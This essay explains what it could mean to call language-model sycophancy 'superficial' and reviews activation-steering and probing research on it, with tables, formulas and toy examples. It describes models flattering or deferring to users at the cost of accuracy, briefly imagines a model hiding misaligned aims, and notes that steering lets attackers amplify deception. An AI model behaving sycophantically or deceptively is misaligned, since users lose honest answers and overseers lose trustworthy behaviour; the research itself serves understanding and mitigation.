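# What it means to call a learned language-model behaviour superficial, and what steering sycophancy shows

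## Five claims behind the word "superficial"

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, defer to or flatter the user in ways that make its answers less accurate or candid. Since 2023 researchers have been able to increase or reduce it without retraining the model, by adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to its internal activations while it runs. When they stop adding the vector, the model's original behaviour returns.

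"Superficial" can mean at least five things, and a steering experiment is much more relevant to some of them than to others. Showing that a vector can suppress sycophancy is therefore not enough to conclude that sycophancy is superficial. To see which meanings the experiment is relevant to, it helps to know how a model becomes an assistant and what the vector acts on.

### From text predictor to assistant

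A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) describe a standard training recipe of at least three stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of arbitrary text. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, can continue a document in almost any voice, but it has not been trained to act as an assistant, so it may follow a question with more questions.

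The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on curated pairs of instructions and responses. Preference optimization follows, using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which an annotator preferred, to push the model towards the preferred kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a second model that learns to predict the annotators' preferences, while direct preference optimization does not use that second model. Some developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Most researchers have blamed the preference stage for sycophancy, arguing that annotators tend to like agreement. Yang and colleagues disagree and argue that most of it originates earlier.

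The network turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. The running vector is called the residual stream. The numbers in it are activations, which change with every prompt, while the weights, which determine what each layer computes, stay fixed once training ends.

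A direction is a vector in this space along which examples with and without a behaviour differ. Researchers usually find one by averaging the activations for each kind of example and taking the difference. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations without changing the weights. The behaviour should increase when the multiple is positive and decrease when it is negative.

Nina Rimsky (2023), in *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, gives a homely example from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small assistant model from Meta. The user proposes eating only dessert at every meal and asks for an opinion. When Rimsky adds the sycophancy vector, the model calls this "a great idea" and predicts that everyone will love it. When she subtracts the vector, the model respectfully disagrees and recommends a balanced diet. (So, as it happens, does the model with no steering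 at all.)

That is only one kind of sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and classified the behaviours in them by whether the response panders to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Most of the papers (44) study open capitulation on matters of fact. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, nearly all of whom called sycophancy a significant problem, but who disagreed considerably about which behaviours count as sycophancy. They were divided over softened criticism, for instance, but not over blatant flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) points out that some researchers studying model internals assume a single mechanism and others assume several, usually without testing either assumption. "Sycophancy" is therefore a loose word too, and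 a conclusion about one form of it need not hold for the others.

### The five senses

Someone who calls sycophancy superficial might be making any of these claims:

- It is localized: a small, identifiable part of the network, or of its activation space, produces it.
- It is cheap to reverse: a little data, a few changed parameters or a short added program will remove it.
- It is not goal-directed: the model does not choose it because of an expected outcome, such as approval, and would go on doing it even if its beliefs about what brings approval changed.
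- It is narrow: the model shows it in situations close to those where it learnt it, and the habit does not spread to different ones.
- It is absent from the pretrained model: the base model does not do it, and post-training put it there.

| Sense of "superficial" | Opposite | Observation that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Localized | Spread across many parts of the network | Disable one small part or direction. Sycophancy should vanish across varied prompts, and disabling a random part of the same size should have no such effect. |
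| Cheap to reverse | Removable only with extensive retraining | Look for the smallest dataset, weight change or added program that removes the behaviour, and check the result on new prompts. |
| Not goal-directed | Chosen for an expected outcome | Change the model's beliefs about what brings approval or reward, hold the rest of the situation fixed, and see whether the behaviour stays put. |
| Narrow | Spreads to unlike situations | Train sycophancy in or out in one setting, then measure it in settings that the training left out. |
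| Absent from the pretrained model | Present before post-training | Put the same questions to the base model, in a format it can handle, and compare it with the assistant built on it. |

A steering experiment is very similar to the tests for whether a behaviour is localized and how easily it can be changed. It is not very similar to the other tests unless the experimenter also varies what the model represents as true, its setting, or the training stage it comes from.

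The differences between the five claims matter because the claims have different consequences. When people ask whether sycophancy is superficial, they want to know two different things: whether developers can fix it, and whether it is a sign of something worse.

If a little data removes sycophancy, that helps anyone who wants to ship a less sycophantic model soon, but it is weak evidence about what else the model might do. Localization is useful in a similar way, because an engineer who knows which part of the network produces sycophancy knows where to intervene and what to monitor. The intervention is only worthwhile, though, if that part does not also handle wanted behaviour, such as agreeing with a user who is right.

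The question of goals matters mainly for the warning. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites Ajeya Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as people who "do whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". A model like that would flatter because flattery works, and would presumably do something else if that worked better. Suppressing the flattery would therefore remove the most visible symptom but leave the underlying problem in place. If a model agrees out of something like habit, no such goal lies behind the behaviour, and suppressing it would more or less fix the sycophancy.

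Ye and colleagues note that the early safety literature often kept this strategic picture and that recent research has largely set it aside. They treat sycophancy as a pattern in outputs, without assuming intent, because intent is not directly observable in most experiments. This seems a sensible convention for measurement, but a paper that follows it leaves open whether the model has goals.

If a model's sycophancy is narrow, limited to political opinions for example, it predicts little about the model's conduct elsewhere, which is reassuring. But a fix can be narrow too, and one learnt on political opinions may not help a user who wants an honest opinion of a business plan.

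Whether the pretrained model already had the behaviour determines where in the pipeline a remedy belongs. A developer who thinks post-training created the behaviour will change the post-training data. If the behaviour was already there, the developer has to train it out at a later stage or change the pretraining data as well. For this reason, Yang and colleagues warn that interventions aimed only at the preference stage may not be enough.

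### A superficial behaviour and a superficial change

"Superficial" may also describe either the behaviour, which is the model's agreeing with people, or the change that training made, which is the difference between the base model and the assistant. One can be superficial without the other.

Suppose the base model was trained on a lot of flattery and can imitate a flatterer in detail, inferring the user's politics from a few hints and adjusting its arguments to suit, and post-training only makes this character appear more often. The change is then slight, perhaps a small shift along one direction, but the behaviour draws on extensive and intricate learning. Conversely, heavy retraining that alters most of the weights might only teach the model to start every reply with a compliment.

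Much of the technical literature that uses the word applies it to the change that training makes to a model. The superficial alignment hypothesis, for example, holds that models learn most of what they know in pretraining and that post-training merely surfaces it. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of argument for the hypothesis. One is based on how little data it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task, and another on how few parameters have to change. The third, which they call the inference-control view, is based on the fact that a well-chosen prompt or a simple change to the code that runs the model is sometimes enough, without any change to the weights.

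The inference-control view is the closest thing in this literature to the argument from steering, since steering also leaves the weights frozen. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask how little one must add to a pretrained model to make it good at a task such as translation, while someone who subtracts a sycophancy vector usually starts from a finished assistant and asks how little it takes to stop it doing something. Inferring that training added little because a behaviour is easy to stop takes at least one extra premise, namely that the intervention undoes what training did rather than blocking it somewhere downstream. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also write of "adapting" models where others write of "aligning" them, to avoid confusion with AI safety research, and keep "alignment" in the hypothesis's name only for historical reasons.

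### What people have concluded from steering

Rimsky's 2023 post contains an early version of the inference, though her conclusion is about localization and does not use the word "superficial". She hypothesized that the model has a high-level node that sets the relative priority of sounding good to the user and describing reality honestly. Because steering at a single layer can shift the behaviour so easily, she inferred "a concentrated decision point" rather than a diffuse collection of weakly related heuristics. She added that steering works at several layers, so no single block of the network can fully explain the behaviour.

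A node that controls the trade-off between pleasing the user and telling the truth is close to being a goal, which is far from a mere habit. On Rimsky's reading, sycophancy would be superficial in the first sense and quite possibly the opposite of superficial in the third.

Alex Turner, who came up with the original idea of steering by adding activations, gave the most hopeful response. In a comment, he wondered whether Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, could just compute a sycophancy vector for Claude and subtract it. Turner (2023), in *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions*, went further and suggested that steering might easily solve some alignment problems that are hard to solve with fine-tuning. When commenters pressed him to explain the difference, he compared steering to changing someone's mood. A person who has learnt always to turn towards the donut shop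 has nothing more to learn at that junction, but you could still put them more in the mood for donuts. He proposed that steering makes a model use its existing machinery differently, while fine-tuning rewires that machinery. He said the analogy might be wrong.

Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, doubted that steering had revealed anything special. In the comments on Rimsky's post, he guessed that Meta had not bothered to train against obvious sycophancy, and that such training would have removed it. He limited this claim to sycophancy that human labellers can readily recognize. The claim is about how easily training can remove the behaviour, and it does not depend on steering. He saw steering, at least in its simple form, as "just some different way to influence models", roughly comparable to ordinary training but with different built-in tendencies.

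Another participant in that discussion doubted that the standard test questions measure pandering at all. The models may only have learnt, correctly, that text with a slant tends to continue with that slant. If so, the behaviour would come from pretraining rather than from a goal of pleasing anyone.

One comment thread thus already contains four of the five senses, and its participants could disagree about one while agreeing about another. A comment under Turner's post also raised the worry about hidden goals. The commenter imagined a model that conceals misaligned aims and gives the right answers while it waits for an opportunity. They suggested that fine-tuning might only reinforce the concealment, whereas a vector might expose the model's real reasoning. Turner thought the example was overcomplicated.

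Later work is still hopeful, though usually in more modest terms. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which covers sycophancy along with traits such as making things up, presents the vectors as a partial way to understand how models acquire such traits and how developers might control them. It also acknowledges that steering against a trait after training can reduce some of the model's general ability. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) offers insight into controlling sycophancy with a simple linear probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations. These claims are about control, and any conclusion about the model's goals is the reader's own inference.

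On the cautious side, Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, asks whether a vector that reduces sycophantic agreement also reduces agreement with plain facts. He concludes that researchers may be able to read information from a model's activations without being able to control its behaviour by changing them. He does not claim that steering is fundamentally limited, and he leaves open that better methods would pass his test. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) proposes a protocol for validating steering claims that includes checking that the activations carry the relevant information before intervening on it.

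Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest to explicitly denying the inference. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, they call sycophancy "not a surface-level artifact", but they mean its position in the network. They argue that a user's opinion overrides what the model has learnt, and that this happens in the later layers. Those layers are also the nearest to the output, so someone else could describe the same finding as shallow. Either way, the finding is about where the behaviour arises and doesn't address how easily it can be changed or what the model's goals are.

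*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion, treating ease of steering as a sign of depth. It presents the steerability of hallucination, deception and power-seeking as alarming, arguing that behaviours so easy to amplify must have distinct, coherent representations inside the model, and it describes them as something like "primitive" drives. Ease of steering also gives an attacker a low-effort way to make a model worse.

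## How sycophancy is steered, and how well it works

The procedure behind these hopes and doubts is mostly averaging and addition. The best-known version is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. (Nina Panickssery is the Nina Rimsky of the dessert example.)

### The method step by step

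CAA starts with pairs of replies that differ in sycophancy and, ideally, in nothing else. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in which users describe themselves and then ask for the model's opinion. In one, Harjit, a committed Sikh, asks whether the assistant agrees more that living by Sikh teachings is essential for spiritual fulfilment or that these teachings are a noble path but not the only one. The researchers had the model read each question twice, without generating any text, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer attached and once with the letter of the other.

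They then recorded the residual stream at the position of the letter, at one layer, and subtracted the second recording from the first. The average over N pairs is the sycophancy vector for that layer:

v = (1/N) × Σ [a(question, sycophantic letter) − a(question, other letter)]

a(…) stands for the recorded activations. The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two copies have in common, such as the topic of Sikhism. It doesn't cancel the difference between the letters "A" and "B", but averaging does if the sycophantic answer is A about half the time. For sycophancy, N was 1,000.

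Each layer yields its own vector. To choose one, Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer on 50 questions held out from the averaging and looked for the largest effect. This was around layer 13 of 32 in the chat model with 7 billion parameters (7B), and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. They report their multiple-choice results on the same 50 questions, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

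While the model generates a reply, the program running it replaces the activation vector h at the chosen layer with

h' = h + αv

where α, which can be positive or negative, sets the strength. CAA does this at every token after the user's prompt, while some later researchers do it at the prompt's tokens too. If α is too large in either direction the text deteriorates, so researchers look for a value that changes the behaviour and leaves the writing intact.

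Here is a toy example with two numbers in place of several thousand. Suppose two pairs of replies produce these activations:

| | Sycophantic reply | Other reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3, 4) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Pair 2 | (5, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 0) |

The mean difference is v = (2, 1). A user presents a bad business plan, and the activation is h = (4, 3). Suppose that the later layers add the activation's two numbers, and that the model praises the plan if the total is above 5. Without steering, the total is 7, so the user gets praise. With α = −1, h' = (4, 3) − (2, 1) = (2, 2), so the total is 4 and the user gets criticism. With α = +1, the total is 10, so the user still gets praise. In a real network, the later layers do something far more complicated than a sum, and nobody knows exactly what.

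### Llama 2: a weak effect on a mild case

Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA on sycophancy and six other behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. On multiple-choice questions, they measured the average probability the model assigned to the sycophantic answer. They also wrote open-ended questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate from 0 to 10 how much the replies favoured agreeing with the user over being accurate.

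| Model and test | Vector subtracted (α = −1) | No steering | Vector added (α = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, multiple choice (probability) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 13B, multiple choice (probability) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 7B, open-ended (rating out of 10) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

Subtracting the vector reduced sycophancy in all three tests, but adding it increased sycophancy only in the open-ended one. On multiple-choice questions, adding it made the sycophantic answer slightly less likely. Panickssery and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the result for sycophancy when they write that CAA steers the multiple-choice results consistently for every behaviour they tested. Sycophancy had the smallest gap of the seven behaviours between adding and subtracting. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it, adding the vector raised the probability of the corrigible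 answer in the 13B model from 0.57 to 0.83.

The open-ended ratings move in the right direction, but they are all very low. The unsteered model scores 0.58 out of 10, which leaves little sycophancy to remove, so halving the score is a small improvement.

CAA compares fairly well with the alternatives. A system prompt telling the 13B model to think for itself and always be truthful lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60, whereas subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56. Fine-tuning the 7B model on the non-sycophantic answers had a much stronger effect on multiple-choice questions, lowering the probability to 0.29, but it left the open-ended rating at 0.58. Unlike the vector, the fine-tuning did not carry over to a new format. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to optimize the fine-tuning, so these results don't establish what training can do.

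Panickssery and colleagues also checked for side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, subtracting the vector raised the score by 0.01 in the 7B model and 0.02 in the 13B model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, subtracting it from the 13B model lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.58. They do not consider this drop significant. But each question had only two options, so guessing would score 0.50, and the model lost 0.05 of its 0.13 advantage over guessing.

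### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, need only a description of the behaviour, whereas CAA needs a set of labelled questions about it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a strong language model turns a trait's name and description, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery", into pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair to elicit the trait and one to suppress it.

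The model then answers questions under both kinds of prompt. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow Chen and colleagues in using 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction. A second model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the pipeline discards replies that fail on either. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the pipeline averages the activations over all tokens in each remaining reply, then over replies. It subtracts the suppressing average from the eliciting one and averages the differences over the five pairs of prompts. The pipeline then selects the layer by testing steering strength. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Alibaba, this is layer 20 of 28.

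A CAA vector comes from a single answer letter that the researchers supplied, while a persona vector comes from whole replies that the model wrote when told to be sycophantic. Those replies are closer to the flattery that users encounter, but the vector may also capture other effects of playing a role on request.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, ran Chen and colleagues' pipeline unmodified on three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. When they subtracted the sycophancy vector during generation, sycophancy fell below 6% in every model, and coherence stayed above 89%. However, the models were not very sycophantic before steering. Their initial scores for the two traits studied, sycophancy and hallucination, ranged from 4% to 34%.

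Other experiments started with models that behaved more sycophantically, and had mixed results. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), steering changed a Llama model's rate of sycophancy by 59 percentage points on opinions and 22 on factual questions. It only moved the rate of a Gemma model (from Google's open family) between 63% and 82%, so that model stayed sycophantic most of the time.

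An ordinary prompt can reduce sycophancy more than a persona vector does. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared ways of steering Llama 3.1 8B on 50 scenarios. A judge model checked the replies for three signs of sycophancy: validating the user, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's framing. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more sycophantic, replies averaged 0.43 with a persona vector, and 0.33 and 0.37 with two anti-sycophancy prompts from earlier papers. Bohacek and colleagues' own method also averaged 0.33. It breaks the activations into tens of thousands of more interpretable components and switches off those that grow steadily as replies become more sycophantic. Scores varied a lot between scenarios, so the ranking is tentative.

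Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer a reason why steering vectors often work less well than prompts. They measured how far a prompt that asks for sycophancy shifts the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at each token of the reply. The shift is large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas constant steering adds the same αv at every token. They then trained a small add-on to imitate the prompt by setting the steering strength at each token, and it outperformed constant steering. A fixed vector therefore only roughly reproduces the prompt's effect on the model's activations.

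### Using the vector in fine-tuning

Persona vectors also have two uses in training, one of which is to predict how a dataset will affect a model. Researchers run the training examples through the model and measure how far the activations lie along the sycophancy vector. A high score suggests that training on the data will make the model more sycophantic, so a developer might filter those examples out. Yang and colleagues used a CAA vector to score the data from each training stage of open models, after checking that the vector could both increase and reduce sycophancy. They stress that a high score does not prove the data caused the behaviour.

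In the other use, preventative steering, developers *add* the sycophancy vector while they fine-tune the model. Because the vector already produces the sycophancy found in the training data, training has less error to correct by changing the weights. When the developers remove the vector afterwards, much of the sycophancy should disappear too.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ordinary medical data, which does not make the model more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score fell from a modest baseline to about zero, and its MMLU accuracy barely changed. Tang and colleagues ran a harder test, training on data meant to instil the trait. Fine-tuning without steering raised trait scores to 89–100%. With preventative steering at the highest strength they tried, sycophancy was still 59.8% in Qwen2.5-7B,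 27.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and 76.4% in Qwen2.5-14B. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which might explain part of the difference.

How well preventative steering works also depends on the vector. In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model on maths problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right, so that the model could learn to confirm whatever the user said. They compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompts and drops the request afterwards. Steering with a vector made from prompts close to the task left less sycophancy than inoculation, with no loss in maths performance, but a commenter pointed out that a vector made from more general prompts did worse than inoculation.

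### Vectors made without sycophancy data

All the vectors so far come from examples of sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors made without such examples can also steer it. They took vectors from a public library of roles, which was not made with sycophancy in mind. Each vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays a role and when it answers as its usual self. The researchers used sycophancy questions to choose the steering strength, but tested on a largely separate set.

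The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. Each question appeared in both answer orders, because Gemma 2 27B chose option A 93% of the time. A model that ignored the user's opinion would therefore agree with the user in about 50% of cases. Gemma agreed in 59.7% and Qwen 3 32B in 84%. The main measure was the sycophancy logit, the log-probability of the answer that matches the user's opinion minus that of the other answer. Before steering, it was 1.01 for Gemma and 3.00 for Qwen.

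| Vector | Gemma: change in logit | Gemma: change in rate (points) | Qwen: change in logit | Qwen: change in rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA sycophancy vector | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (mean of ten, same strength as the roles) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

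Kelkar and colleagues' headline figures are that the vectors for the three sceptical roles achieved, on average, 68% of the targeted vector's effect on the logit in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Measured instead by which answers the models preferred, the averages are about 103% for Gemma and 62% for Qwen. Qwen's figure is lower on this measure mainly because the Judge vector greatly weakened the model's preference for the sycophantic answer but seldom reversed it. On both measures, vectors built without sycophancy data recover most of the effect.

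Some of the effect in Qwen may depend little on the vector's direction. Ten random vectors, added at the same strength as the roles, lowered Qwen's logit by 0.76 on average, though the effect varied widely. The sceptical roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average, and the targeted vector did no better when compared with random vectors at its own strength. Random vectors had very little effect in Gemma, so the evidence that the sceptical roles have a specific effect is much stronger there.

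Vectors for agreeable roles had little effect on sycophancy in Gemma, although they should have increased it if roles lie along a single scale from contrary to compliant. Gemma had plenty of room to become more sycophantic, but the Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator vectors changed the logit by only −0.05, +0.10 and +0.05. Qwen is a poor test because it was already near the ceiling and the Pacifist vector made it repeat itself. A sceptical-sounding role name also does not guarantee the direction of the effect. Adding the Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but Kelkar and colleagues had to subtract them to reduce it in Qwen.

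### How different vectors can suppress the same behaviour

The Skeptic vector is nearly at right angles to the CAA sycophancy vector, so it isn't just that vector with its sign reversed. Kelkar and colleagues compared each role's vector with the CAA vector using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Every role's similarity was between −0.17 and 0.17. In Gemma, the sceptical roles' similarities were zero or slightly positive, so adding one of these vectors made the model less sycophantic even though it moved the activations, if anything, slightly towards the CAA vector.

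The toy example shows how this can happen. The sycophancy vector was (2, 1), and subtracting it from (4, 3) lowered the total from 7 to 4. The vector (1, −2) is at right angles to the sycophancy vector. Adding three times this vector gives (4, 3) + (3, −6) = (7, −3), and the total is again 4. The later layers respond only to the total, so any vector that lowers it will work, though some have to be longer than others.

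Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make the general argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small steering strengths, the change in a model's output is roughly a linear function of the added vector. If this function maps some direction to zero, adding any multiple of that direction to a steering vector doesn't change the result. In the toy example, (1, −1) is such a direction, and adding it to (2, 1) gives (3, 0), which steers exactly as well. Infinitely many vectors then have the same effect, so we can't tell from the outputs which one, if any, the model uses to represent the trait.

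Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They extracted vectors for five traits, including agreeableness, by two methods, and found that vectors with quite different directions had similar effects. In one case the two vectors pointed partly in opposite directions. But the effects would also be similar if neither vector did very much.

Another possibility is that sycophancy depends on several steps, such as registering the user's opinion, giving it weight and wording a reply around it. Blocking any one of them would stop it. This would also help to explain why the agreeable roles had so little effect, since supplying one step would not produce the whole behaviour. Kelkar and colleagues' results cannot show which explanation is right, and they note that vectors at right angles may still act through the same mechanism further on.

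A vector can suppress sycophancy without being its cause, which is important for the argument about superficiality. For example, adding a Skeptic vector can reduce sycophancy, but nobody supposes that post-training made these models sycophantic by subtracting that vector.

### What a successful experiment establishes

A successful steering experiment shows that adding a particular vector, at a particular layer and strength, caused a measured change in one model's outputs on a given set of prompts. The causal claim is secure because the steered and unsteered runs differ only in the vector. If random vectors of the same length have much less effect, the experiment also shows that the vector's direction matters.

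The result may not hold for another model. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports a failed search for such a direction. A lower sycophancy score also doesn't show that only sycophancy changed, since the vector that Buchan tested turned out to capture agreement in general.

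## Superficial as localized in the network

Steering can work at a single layer, but this isn't enough to conclude, much as Rimsky did, that sycophancy has a location. Researchers use "localized" for at least five different claims, and most of the evidence on sycophancy supports the weaker ones.

Some of these claims are about a layer's components, meaning its attention heads and its multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each transformer layer typically has a few dozen heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP, which transforms the vector at each token separately.

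### Five grades of localization

| Claim | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Readable: the activations carry information about whether the model is being sycophantic, or is about to be | Train a probe on some questions and score it on others | Shuffle the labels and repeat |
| Sufficient: adding a direction produces sycophancy | Add it to a run in which the model is not sycophantic | Add a random vector of the same length |
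| Necessary: the model cannot be sycophantic without the direction | Remove it from a run in which the model is sycophantic | Remove a random direction |
| Specific: changing the direction changes sycophancy and leaves similar, wanted behaviour alone | Measure agreement with users who are right as well as with users who are wrong | Compare cases in which the model agreed equally often to begin with |
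| Confined to few components: a handful of heads or MLPs produce sycophancy | Disable them | Disable equally many random ones, and check whether other sets work just as well |

The claims get roughly stronger from top to bottom, although a stronger one does not always imply the weaker ones.

Subtracting a steering vector may look like a test of necessity, but it isn't quite one. Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, however far along the direction it was to start with. To remove a direction, researchers delete exactly as much of it as is present:

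h' = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is the vector scaled to length 1, and h·v̂ measures how far the activation h lies along it. In the earlier toy example, the activation was (4, 3), and the model praised a bad business plan if the two numbers totalled more than 5. Removing the sycophancy direction (2, 1) leaves (−0.4, 0.8), which totals 0.4, so the model stops praising the plan. Adding three times the vector (1, −2) also stopped the praise, but the praise does not depend on that direction. Removing it leaves (4.4, 2.2), which totals 6.6, so the model still praises the plan.

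*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows how to run the test in a real model, though it studies a different behaviour. It describes removing one direction at all 80 layers, because later layers can otherwise add it back. Most of the unwanted behaviour disappeared, but not all of it. Removing a random direction left the behaviour in place but changed the wording of 42 out of 50 replies in one half of the data. This is a good control because the changed wording shows that the random intervention affected the model's output.

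Even a direction that passes all these tests is not a place in the weights. Every earlier layer adds to the residual stream, so the amount of "sycophancy" at layer 15 may be the sum of small contributions from hundreds of components. Steering adds to or subtracts from that sum, and it works whichever components produced the rest. The first four claims in the table can therefore hold for a single direction while the fifth is false.

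### Reading sycophancy from the activations

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues looked for signs of capitulation in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. In each conversation, the model answers a TruthfulQA question, the user doubts the answer and asks whether the model is sure, and the model answers again. The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish conversations where the model abandoned a correct answer from those where it kept the answer.

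Probes detected the difference in many places in the network. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate at layer 15, and a probe on the MLPs reached 97.3% around layer 10. The information was more concentrated among attention heads, where only a few in the middle layers gave high accuracy.

The task may have been easy for these probes. The example conversations include the model's second reply, which often opens with an apology, so a probe might only need to detect that the model has already given in. Predicting this before the reply is harder. Aamir and Adil, in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tried to do it in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, using trivia questions and four kinds of pushback, from bare doubt to an emotional appeal. They recorded the residual stream just before the second reply and computed the mean difference between conversations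 in which the model then switched to a wrong answer and those in which it kept its answer.

They scored this direction by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen conversation in which the model switched lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen one in which it held firm. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if two switching conversations lie at 5 and 3 along the direction and two firm ones lie at 4 and 1, the switching conversation is further along in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

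In a pilot with Qwen, the AUROC was 0.81 when Aamir and Adil tested the direction on the same examples they had used to compute it. It fell to 0.53 when they scored each question with a direction computed from the other questions. The pilot had only 52 conversations, covering 13 questions, and each activation vector contains 1,536 numbers. With so many numbers and so few examples, the method can separate the examples used to compute the direction under almost any labelling, even a meaningless one.

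The full experiment had over 300 conversations per model. The best cross-validated AUROC was 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, far below the 0.70 that they had set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. They also repeated the procedure with shuffled labels to estimate chance performance. Qwen's result was barely above the resulting threshold of 0.574, and Llama's was below its threshold of 0.581. As a positive control, they looked for a direction that distinguishes prompts with pushback from prompts without it, and got an AUROC of 1.00 in both models. This shows that the procedure can find a strong direction, but this one was easy to find because prompts with pushback are longer and have a different format.

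The result doesn't show that sycophancy has no internal representation, even in these models. Aamir and Adil tested one kind of direction, at one token position, in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each model, they had fewer than 50 questions that produced both outcomes. They did not test larger models, attention heads, nonlinear probes or representations that need several dimensions. The result does justify suspicion of any direction that researchers have scored only on the examples they built it from.

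This result is also not evidence that steering fails, because Aamir and Adil did not test steering. They had planned a causal test only if the direction passed their threshold, and it did not. They treat readability as a prerequisite for steering at the same place in the network, which seems too strong. Adding a vector might change the model's answer even if natural variation along that vector predicts nothing, as (1, −2) could in the toy example.

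### Reading is easier than writing

Conversely, information that is easy to read can be hard to use, which Buchan calls readable but not writable. Genadi and colleagues found such a gap when they steered the model with their probes' directions. The table shows how often the model dropped an initially correct answer.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
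| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Probe direction in selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random direction in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the selected heads was the only intervention that helped in both models. Probes on the residual stream were almost perfect, but steering along their directions didn't help in Gemma, and in Llama it did no better than steering the heads in a random direction. Steering MLPs at several layers at once sometimes produced gibberish.

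The evidence for the heads is much stronger in Llama than in Gemma. The published percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions, which would mean that steering reduced the number of lost answers from 35 to 31 in Gemma and from 44 to 21 in Llama. Part of the drop in Llama may come from disturbing the heads at all, since steering in a random direction also helped. The same settings reduced capitulation in both models on two other sets of questions, but sometimes only by about a percentage point.

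Steering the heads did not simply make the models keep their answers whenever they were challenged. Genadi and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that Gemma corrected about 39% of its initially wrong answers after steering, up from 24%, while Llama corrected about 22%, down slightly from 25%.

They conclude that capitulation is localized to a sparse set of heads. Their comparison shows that these heads are a good place to apply this kind of vector, but it doesn't show whether sycophancy comes from them. An older debate about editing facts shows why these are separate questions.

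### Where a fact is and where an edit works

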